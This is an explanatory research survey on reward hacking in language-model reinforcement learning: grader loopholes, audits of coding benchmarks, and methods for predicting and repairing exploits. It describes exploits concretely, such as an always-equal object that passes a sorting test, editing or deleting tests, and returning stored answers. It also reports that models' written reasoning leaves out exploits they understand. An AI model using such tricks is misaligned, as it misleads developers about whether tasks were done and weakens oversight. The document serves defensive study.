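# Whether language models can anticipate exploits in their own reinforcement-learning environments

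## What it means to anticipate an exploit in a training environment

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it mainly for mathematics, coding and, increasingly, office work with software tools. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Developers prefer to find a grader's weaknesses before training, and language models can help because they can read and write code. A model might even predict which weaknesses it would learn to exploit if developers trained it with that grader.

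### How the training works

An environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores its attempts. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe several. In one, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another, the model searches a replica of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on given dates. The grader can also be a second language model that marks the attempt against a rubric.

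A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In each training cycle, the policy produces several rollouts for each task in a batch, the grader gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights so that outputs resembling the high-scoring ones become more probable. The slightly changed policy then attempts the next batch. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run in which one batch held 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, about 25,000 attempts.

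Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes the policy towards or away from that attempt. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, the model learns nothing from the task, which is why some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. For a pass-or-fail grader that passes a share q of eight attempts, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of each passing attempt as √(7(1−q)/(8q)). If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about 2.5, and if six pass, each has an advantage of about 0.5. The update therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the only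 passing attempt on a hard task, even if that attempt passed by using an exploit.

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), builders of coding environments usually take a public repository from before a known bug fix and give the model a description of the bug. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, then determine the reward. A policy can earn the reward by fixing the bug, but it can also earn it by changing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success code.

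### A loophole in a sorting task

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The test runs the function on the list 3, 1, 2 and uses `==` to check that the output equals the list 1, 2, 3. An honest solution calls `sorted()`. But Python evaluates `==` by calling the `__eq__` method of the object on the left, and programmers can define that method for their own classes. A function can therefore pass the test without sorting anything by returning an object whose `__eq__` method always returns True.

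A loophole is a flaw that lets an attempt earn reward without achieving the intended goal. Here, the loophole is that the test relies on the object's own definition of equality. An exploit is a concrete output that uses a loophole, such as the code that returns the always-equal object. A task counts as hackable once someone has shown that at least one exploit earns reward on it.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, left this loophole and two others open in a set of programming problems and trained open-weight models on them. In their illustration, one model actually sorts at step 20. At step 40 it returns the always-equal object and treats this as a correct solution in its written reasoning. At step 80 it expresses doubt in its reasoning. By step 140 it writes that the object does not solve the problem but will pass the tests.

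Their definition of a hack sets two rewards side by side. For a task x and a submitted answer a, R(x, a) is the proxy reward, the score that the grader gives. R*(x, a) is the intended reward, a score for how well the answer achieves what the designers wanted. Both run from 0 to 1. The pair (x, a) is a hack when

R(x, a) ≥ τ_R and R*(x, a) ≤ τ_G,

where τ_R is a high threshold and τ_G a low one. Beigi and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.1 in practice, with R as the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite and R* as the score on the complete one. An answer below 0.8 on the incomplete suite is an ordinary failure. An answer that passes there and scores between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete suite counts as narrow but honest, which keeps half-right programs out of the tally of hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed built on an arithmetic puzzle, needs no middle band: a hack there has a proxy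 reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

The training algorithm receives only the reward, R. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model was trained with a grader that rewarded correct answers and hacks equally. Its reward rose while its correctness fell. An earlier example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), involved an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race, and scored on average 20% higher than human players.

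Outside purpose-built experiments, nobody has R*; if developers could compute it easily, they would train on it. Auditors use a stand-in, often a reference solution that they accept as correct and compare other attempts with. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, counts a code change as an exploit if it passes the tests and behaves differently from the reference (the "gold patch", in coding studies). The comparison matters because a model can present a correct fix as an exploit. Rajan asked a model for changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and withheld the gold patch. Of the 91 changes that passed, 28 matched the gold patch apart from trivial differences.

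### Finding, predicting and reporting

Anticipating an exploit involves finding a loophole, predicting that training will reinforce this particular model's use of it, and reporting truthfully on both. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

An audit tries to find loopholes in an environment before or during training. The auditor reads the environment or attacks it, then determines whether a proposed exploit is real by running it and checking the result against the intended goal. Such flaws are common. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models acting as attackers found exploits for 22% of the 1,860 tasks. A confirmed exploit is a flaw in the environment regardless of which model later trains there.

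Predicting an exploit also depends on the policy and the training procedure, because training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it in some rollout. Lyu and colleagues separated the grader's effect from the policy's in experiments where language models graded mathematics answers. Some of these graders accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The policy learned to exploit such a pattern in 12 of the main runs, but in only 6 of them was the first pattern exploited the one that the grader accepted most often. Multiplying each pattern's acceptance rate by how often the starting policy produced it correctly identified the first pattern exploited in all 12. The researchers had first fine-tuned the policy to produce these patterns, since the original model almost never did (19 responses in 174,760). Their runs therefore provide evidence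 about which loophole a policy exploits first, but little about how often such hacking arises without such fine-tuning.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI reports that it built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, then had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking. EleutherAI suspects the choice of model was the reason, because in its fine-tuning experiments the Qwen 3 family carried hacking over from one coding problem to others much less readily than the GPT-OSS family did. One model may therefore use a loophole that another does not.

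A forecast can also identify the right exploit but get the timing wrong. The onset of reward hacking is the point in training when it becomes frequent and stays so. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, place it at the first step where at least half of the rollouts involve hacking. In their coding runs, the onset shifted with the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per task and the learning rate, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. Starting models that hacked more sometimes reached the onset later. A model can't learn this from the environment's code, so anyone asking it to forecast the timing has to include the training recipe, and the best answer is a range.

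Truthful reporting is a separate matter, because a model may know about an exploit and not mention it. Beigi and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote while solving tasks with their answers to direct questions about the finished solutions. Nearly a third of the understanding of exploits that the models showed in their answers was missing from their reasoning. But a model can also give a false report without concealing anything. At step 40, the model in the sorting example described its trick as a correct solution, and it may not have known otherwise. Distinguishing ignorance from concealment requires independent evidence of what the model knows. Behavioural self-awareness is also relevant, meaning a fine-tuned model's ability to describe, without being trained to do so, a tendency it has learned.

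Recognising an exploit after the fact is easier than anticipating one, and people often mistake it for foresight. In the direct questions of Beigi and colleagues, the model sees a finished answer and judges whether it is right, whether the tests would accept it, and by what mechanism, so it doesn't have to search for an exploit itself. The researchers found that the model's scores on these questions help them forecast later hacking, but the model doesn't make that forecast. The auditing agent in *MiMo-V2.6* also works by recognition. It receives four completed rollouts of a task, with the tests and a reference patch, and flags passing solutions that it judges incorrect.

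Prompts can also reveal the exploits a model is supposed to anticipate. Even the neutral prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes the exploit mechanisms as behaviour that language models have shown during reinforcement learning, so a model that then names one of them has already read about it in the prompt.

### Whose environment it is

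An auditor may be the model that goes into training, an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from some point in training), or a different model. Audits with a different model are useful, but they test a model's foresight about its own training only indirectly. Rajan used two Claude models as attackers, and the result depended heavily on which one attacked. With the tests unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of 49 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, on average over three runs. An auditor may list flaws that the trained policy will never reach if it is stronger than the policy, or miss flaws that the policy will find if it is weaker.

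Using the same model removes this mismatch only at the start. The policy changes as it trains, so a model that forecasts its own exploits before training is predicting how a later version of itself will behave. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that reinforcement learning was associated with substantially higher rates of hacking on identical tasks. The MiMo-V2.6 developers planned for such changes. Before training, they ran a dedicated hack agent on their environments, repaired what it found, and repeated the process until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. They still audited rollouts throughout training because the evolving policy might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes an audit before launch, followed by 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories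 during the run, though some of the problems it describes were broken tasks rather than loopholes.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the same starting model in simulated systems of regulation. One copy searches for profitable strategies through repeated prompting, while the other trains by reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts allowed. This isolates what training adds to search. The design doesn't test self-prediction, because neither copy has to say what training would do to it.

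### Scoring a forecast

Recall and precision can measure how well a model anticipates exploits. Suppose that before training, a model names 8 loopholes in an environment. Developers train it there without repairing anything, and it learns to use 3 loopholes, 2 of which it had named. Recall, the share of the used loopholes that the model had named, is 2/3. Precision as a forecast, the share of the named loopholes that the model learned to use, is 2/8. If all 8 are real flaws, the same list has a precision of 8/8 as an audit. Audit precision is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the environment, while forecast precision is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can predict its own learning.

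A model can raise its recall by naming every flaw it can think of, so recall means little without precision or a limit on the length of the list. Counting loopholes also ignores how heavily the policy uses each one. If the unnamed loophole in the example accounted for nine hacks in ten, a recall of 2/3 would make the forecast look better than it was. A single training run also gives limited evidence for scoring a forecast. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the first successful pattern tended to displace the rest, which left one or two exploited patterns per run. A named loophole that goes unused in one run may therefore be used in the next.

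Published recall figures can also measure how well a model discovers known flaws, whether or not a policy would exploit them in training. For their historical cases, for example, Liu and colleagues compute recall against a list of loopholes that real institutions later closed, and precision as the share of a model's strategies that match an entry on the list. Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement, and they gave that job to a language model, which agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

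If developers close the loopholes named in a forecast, they can no longer test whether training would have exploited them, and the policy may exploit others instead. Beigi and colleagues copied a model that had already begun to hack and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy. Hacking then concentrated on whichever loophole remained, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. A fair test therefore requires recording the forecast before training and leaving the named loopholes open in at least one copy of the environment.

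## What theory says an audit before training can catch

An audit before training samples far fewer attempts than training does, so it can miss a rare exploit by chance alone. If a policy produces a certain exploit in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, the probability that 100 audit samples all lack it is 0.9999^100, or about 99%. In 100,000 training rollouts, the same exploit would appear ten times on average, and the probability that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding no exploit in 100 samples is compatible with exploit rates of up to about 3%.

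The calculation assumes that rollouts are independent and equally likely to contain the exploit, but an exploit may work on only a few tasks. If it works on 1 task in 100 and appears in 1% of attempts at that task, the average rate across tasks is still 1 in 10,000. An auditor who draws 100 samples from the vulnerable task has a 63% chance of seeing the exploit, but no chance if all the samples come from other tasks.

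The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same, but training changes it. Once an exploit earns reward, updates can make it more common, so later rollouts may contain far more of it than the starting rate suggests. Updates can also make it rarer, for example if the model gets better at solving the tasks honestly.

An auditor can make an exploit more likely to appear by telling the model to look for exploits. If this prompt raises the chance of the exploit appearing in each sample from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then 100 samples have a 63% chance of revealing it. If the prompt raises the chance to 1 in 20, they have a more than 99% chance. But the rate under such a prompt no longer estimates the rate in training, where the prompt only asks the model to do the task, so this method is better for finding loopholes than for predicting which ones the policy will use.

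Statistical extrapolation avoids this problem by keeping the ordinary prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the risk over many more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a similar method on 7,725 queries and reports that estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the worst cases among the rest. Both papers study a fixed model in deployment. Such forecasts would become less reliable as a model's policy changed during training.

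### When training reinforces an exploit

An exploit that appears in a rollout doesn't necessarily spread. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one of eight attempts passes, the mean is 0.125, so the pass has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If six pass, each of them has +0.25. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so an exploit among them isn't reinforced.

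If one of the eight attempts uses an exploit, its advantage is the full +0.875 when it is the only success, but zero when the other seven attempts solve the task honestly. A forecast must therefore account for how often this model solves the task honestly, which an auditor can estimate from ordinary samples.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty using mathematics problems that the base model had tried eight times each. They classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy, then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used. In 7 pairs, the policy learned an exploit only in the run on hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. An accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. The two sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole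 gap.

Language-model graders complicate this because they may accept the same exploit on some problems and reject it on others. On average, the update favours an exploit only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's answers in general. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the forecast exploit was a fake system message, which the grader accepted on 30% of problems. The grader accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the exploit had almost no advantage, and the policy never adopted it.

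A short run may also produce too few successes for the policy to learn a very rare exploit. In a run without the fine-tuning that made exploits common, the policy produced only 5 exploit-like responses in 76,800 and learned none of them. In the main runs, each exploit that spread had first earned reward between 234 and 804 times. The sampling arithmetic therefore gives the chance that an exploit appears, which can be much higher than the chance that the policy learns it.

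### Can a proxy reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer that doesn't depend on any particular training algorithm. Their definition compares two policies, whereas the definition of a hack given earlier concerns a single answer. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

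J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if moving from some policy π′ in the set to another policy π in the set raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. This proxy gives no points for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

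This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the set identically. Considering only policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

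The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. For any true reward, a second theorem guarantees a proxy that is unhackable on the set, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. Each policy has a list of visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The theorem fails if these lists, treated as points, all lie on a single line, because any reward that distinguishes between the policies must then rank them in order along the line, in one direction or the other.

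A finite audit can therefore find nothing wrong with a hackable grader. The grader may correctly rank every behaviour the auditor checks and still misrank others that the policy reaches in training. However much it is audited, a grader is hackable over the set of all randomised policies unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

But the theorem doesn't imply that training will find a misranked policy, or that the loss would be large if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also covers behaviours that are excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight misrankings by how likely optimisation is to reach them. A useful forecast has to estimate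 that likelihood, and the theorem doesn't help with this.

### When correct answers and hacks earn the same reward

Monitoring rewards during training can't replace knowledge of which answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, from September 2026, analyses a pass-or-fail grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and rewards both equally. Every accepted answer might be correct in one version of a task, while some are hacks in another. If training runs on the two versions start from the same weights and use the same random choices, they will sample the same responses, receive the same rewards and make the same updates. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result for both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers.

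This limit doesn't apply to an auditor with some knowledge of the task. A model with knowledge of sorting can recognize that an object that compares equal to everything isn't a sorted list, even though the test accepts it. Language models can be useful auditors because they have such knowledge from outside the training record.

Equal rewards don't keep hacks and correct answers in balance either. In the paper's simplest example, a policy chooses between one correct response, one hack and one response that the grader rejects. If p_G and p_H are the probabilities of the correct response and the hack, and p is their sum, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

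(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

Training increases the frequency of whichever starts out more common, the hack or the correct response, relative to the other. In a real network, learning one response also affects others, so the starting proportions alone don't determine the outcome. They are still another reason to measure how often the model succeeds without the hack before forecasting what it will learn.

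The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers during training, which means obtaining their true labels. The labels are used to work out which change to the weights would make hacks more likely, and the correction pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Any part of the correction that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate grows is removed first, so that probability moves from hacks to correct answers. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every hack the policy produces. When audits cover only a random sample of answers, each caught hack is given more weight (four times as much if the sample is a quarter of the answers), which makes the estimate right on average but noisier.

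The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each, with these average results over five runs:

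| Policy | Accepted by the grader | Correct | Answers audited per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

A simpler correction, which kept the part of the push that affects acceptance, reached similar accuracy more slowly. The setting favoured auditing because the labels were perfect and hacks made up 39% of responses at the start. The experiment therefore supports partial auditing as a way to suppress common hacks, but it didn't test whether anyone could foresee a rare one.

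The choice of which answers to audit also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, first audited the groups with the fewest passing attempts, because an undetected hack has the largest advantage there. They trained a model on LeetCode programming problems, starting when about a quarter of its rollouts were hacks. Their method brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of rollouts were hacks late in training.

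The method also needed to penalise hacks more harshly than ordinary failures. If every passing attempt in a group is a hack and the auditor marks them all as ordinary failures, the rewards become equal and every advantage is zero. The update then stops favouring the hacks but doesn't discourage them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, reports that occasional access to a trusted grader can also be insufficient. In one experiment, using the trusted grader every 10 steps only delayed the damage, and preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps.

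### How to test foresight

If developers repair a predicted loophole before training, the training results can't show whether the prediction was correct or a false alarm. A valid test therefore needs an unrepaired environment, a sealed forecast, and a simple baseline predictor for comparison. The sealed forecast should state what will count as exploitation, so that researchers can't choose a favourable threshold afterwards. It also has to stay out of the policy's prompts and training data, since describing an exploit to the policy could make the policy more likely to use it.

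Zhang (2026) ran much of this design on short Python problems in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Before training, he sampled 16 solutions per problem from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. He then trained one copy of the model with the original tests as the reward and another with the larger set, using the same problems, random seeds and amount of compute. He preregistered the main analyses. The audit scores closely matched where the original tests rewarded wrong answers during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.79 after accounting for difficulty, so the audit did more than identify hard problems.

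Sixteen samples have a 97% chance of revealing an error that occurs in 20% of attempts, but only a 15% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1%. In Zhang's main experiment, the rate of rewarded errors was near its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, so there was little need to anticipate changes in the policy. The labels were also imperfect. Of the answers that the larger test set had marked as wrongly rewarded, Zhang could confirm about 48% as real bugs. The forecast came from counting samples, so the model never had to predict its own behaviour.

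A baseline is most informative where it disagrees with the forecast. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for six runs in which the policy had learned two exploits. They chose these cases so that their combined measure favored one exploit, while either the grader's acceptance rate or how often the policy used each exploit favored the other. The combined measure was right in all six. Deng and colleagues compared their forecasts of timing with an estimate from five training runs of the same recipe, a baseline that takes more compute. For a model that predicts its own exploits, the natural baseline is a count of exploits in its ordinary samples. If its forecast is no better than that count, the test gives no evidence that the model has any further information about what it would learn.

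## Experiments in which models attack and repair environments before training

Developers can audit an environment by telling a language model to cheat in it and then checking whether the model succeeded. This check takes extra work because some models solve the task instead of cheating. Several studies from 2026 ran such attacks on benchmarks, which have the same parts as training environments. Most of these studies also had models repair the graders.

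Rajan's audit ran code to check steps that other pipelines rely on a model to judge. It therefore reports error rates for the attackers, test writers and judges as well as for the environments, which makes it especially useful for evaluating the method.

### From a passing patch to a confirmed exploit

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one because its reference solution didn't pass in the test setup. The remaining 49 come from only two projects, an astronomy library and a web framework.

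The first attacker was Claude Sonnet 4. For each task, it received the bug report (the "issue"), the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix to avoid. It proposed up to three patches (sets of code changes) and rated its confidence in each out of 10. Rajan ran the 127 patches rated 7 or higher. Of these, 25 passed the tests, covering 14 tasks.

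The patches were then compared with the reference solution in two steps. The first compared the changed lines, ignoring spaces and comments, and showed that the attacker had only reproduced the reference on three of the 14 tasks. In the second, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script for each remaining task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script ran twice on the reference, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch. A patch counted as an exploit if its result differed from the reference's on any input, and 18 of the 20 patches tested this way met that criterion. Rajan had already labelled the same 20 by reading them, and the labels agreed with the script on whether each one behaved like the reference.

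This left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%. Without the comparison, the rate would have been 28.6%, the figure reported in the first version of the paper.

### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the attack with Claude Sonnet 5.5, first with the same prompt and then without the excerpt from the reference solution. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where an exploit differs from the reference on an input that the issue states |
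|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

All three rows use the same tests, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in its three runs, but not always the same ones. It hacked 35 different tasks across the three runs, so a single run missed about a fifth of the tasks that the model could hack with the same prompt.

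The right-hand column is much lower because a patch can differ from the reference on inputs the issue didn't mention without being wrong. For example, one of Sonnet 4's patches handled an empty list, as the issue asked, while the reference handled every kind of empty collection. Rajan's scripts marked which inputs the issue described, and a wrong result on one of those is stronger evidence of a bad fix.

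But the stricter count also misses real exploits. Some patches special-cased the example in the tests and did nothing useful for other inputs, so they could match the reference wherever the script used the issue's own example. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found a clear exploit on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), between the scripts' figures of 8.2% and 22.4%. Nobody read the 179 patches from Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference, so there is no comparable figure for the stronger attacker.

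The last row most closely matches the situation of a policy in training, which doesn't see the reference solution. In that setting, 31% of the passing patches were the reference solution, compared with 4% when the attacker saw the excerpt. The attacker named one of these copies a "minimal true fix". Rajan suggests that when a bug is small, the correct fix may be the shortest way to pass the tests, and adds that the model may have memorised solutions to a well-known public benchmark.

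Rajan also tested whether leaderboard results could validate an audit. If models benefit from weak tests, they should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the 28 tasks found hackable in Sonnet 5.5's first run more often than other tasks, by 28.6 percentage points. But flagging every task on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests, honestly or not, gave nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Compared with random selections of equally passable tasks, the hackable tasks from one run didn't stand out clearly (p = 0.09), but tasks hackable in at least two of the three runs did (p = 0.014). Weak tests may have raised the scores somewhat, but most of the gap reflects task difficulty.

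### Wrong fixes in a training set

The same comparison works on data that developers have already used for training. A project called SWE-smith released 5,016 rollouts that its developers used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these rollouts, without reinforcement learning, but the developers kept only rollouts whose patches passed the task's tests.

Rajan extracted 3,973 patches, set aside 280 that matched the reference solution, and tested one patch per task from 12 projects. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (61%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. Some of the wrong fixes checked for the tests' inputs or random seeds and returned stored answers. Others omitted security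 checks or part of the required data. It classified 91 differences as harmless, often because only the order or format of the output had changed, and reached no verdict on 18.

No person labelled these cases. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them without seeing the first verdicts. It confirmed 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the estimate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Both reviewers belong to the same family as the model that wrote the comparison scripts, so they may share its mistakes. The 12 projects weren't a random sample. Rajan had also set aside the patches that matched the reference, so the rate for all the rollouts would be slightly lower.

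Two other training sets had lower rates of wrong fixes. The first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) from R2E-Gym to be wrong fixes, and a stricter review of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces found 9 in 384 (2.3%). These rates are far below the share of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack, but they count attempts rather than tasks, and the agents were working on the tasks rather than trying to cheat. They are more relevant to a developer choosing training data.

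### Repairs also need checking

A natural repair is to add a test that rejects the exploit. Rajan used a quality score to select 11 of the SWE-bench tasks for repair, 8 of which were hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the new tests, and a gate ran each one on the reference solution and discarded the test if the solution failed it.

The model wrote 111 tests in this run, 6 of which gave no clear result. The reference solution passed 40 of the other 105 and failed 65 (61.9%). Each of those 65 tests would have rejected a correct fix, so training a model with them would penalise it for solving the task. The six faulty tests examined more closely contained ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

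A language-model judge then decided, by a vote of three samples, whether each remaining test would block its exploit. Rajan checked these verdicts by running every judged test on both the reference and the exploit. Across four versions of the pipeline, the judge returned 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of them, and 31 were right and 30 wrong. In 14 of the 30 wrong verdicts, the reference failed the test, and all 14 came from the one version that had no gate. In the other 16, both the reference and the exploit passed the test, so it did not block the exploit.

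The gate can't remove errors of this last kind, because a test that accepts everything also accepts the reference. In the three versions with a gate, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 verdicts. A sound check therefore requires that the reference pass the new test and that the exploit fail it. By that standard, the version without a gate repaired 1 of the 8 hackable tasks, although its judge had marked 7 as repaired.

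The main version with a gate repaired two tasks, but Rajan found that it had been working from mostly the wrong exploits. A later run had overwritten a results file, and 19 of the 20 exploits the test writer was trying to block differed from the confirmed ones. A separate script had applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and had run the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. Eight tasks are too few to show which version of the pipeline repairs best, but the faults show that an automated audit can easily report success when it has failed.

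Rajan later applied the two-sided check on a larger scale. Further searching brought the number of wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data to 324, and 290 of them now have a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. For the other 34, none of the tests that the model wrote met both conditions. Running the tests shows that each of the 290 distinguishes the reference from the rejected program, but whether that program is wrong remains a model's judgement. An unusual but correct solution might fail the same test.

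### Graders that reject correct work

Audits by OpenAI mostly found the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, a subset of problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests were more likely in this subset, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also exploited a loophole in SWE-bench Pro by copying the correct solution from a project's commit history.

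The two errors can interact in training. When a grader rejects honest solutions, fewer honest attempts earn reward, so GRPO reinforces successful exploits more strongly. Correcting one error doesn't necessarily remove the other. Maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version. The model had one attempt at each task without seeing the tests and one with access to them, and it hacked 23 of the tasks.

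### Alternating attack and repair

A new test may block one exploit but leave other loopholes in the same task open. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore had models attack a grader, repair it and attack it again.

The researchers first audited 1,968 tasks in which an agent uses a computer's command line. They asked three frontier models to find shortcuts in each task without showing them the grader's code. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks (16%), and the researchers released these tasks with 3,632 successful hacks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

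To confirm hacks, the researchers relied on a language model, which classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. They checked by hand the first 49 tasks with at least one such hack and found no false positives. Even if those 49 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The number of hackable tasks is also uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later paper with several of the same authors, reports the same totals for passing attempts and hacks but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in the audit, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

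Zhong and colleagues' loop has three roles. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the grader to reject that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and if the repaired grader rejects its solution, the system undoes the repair. In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired grader. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

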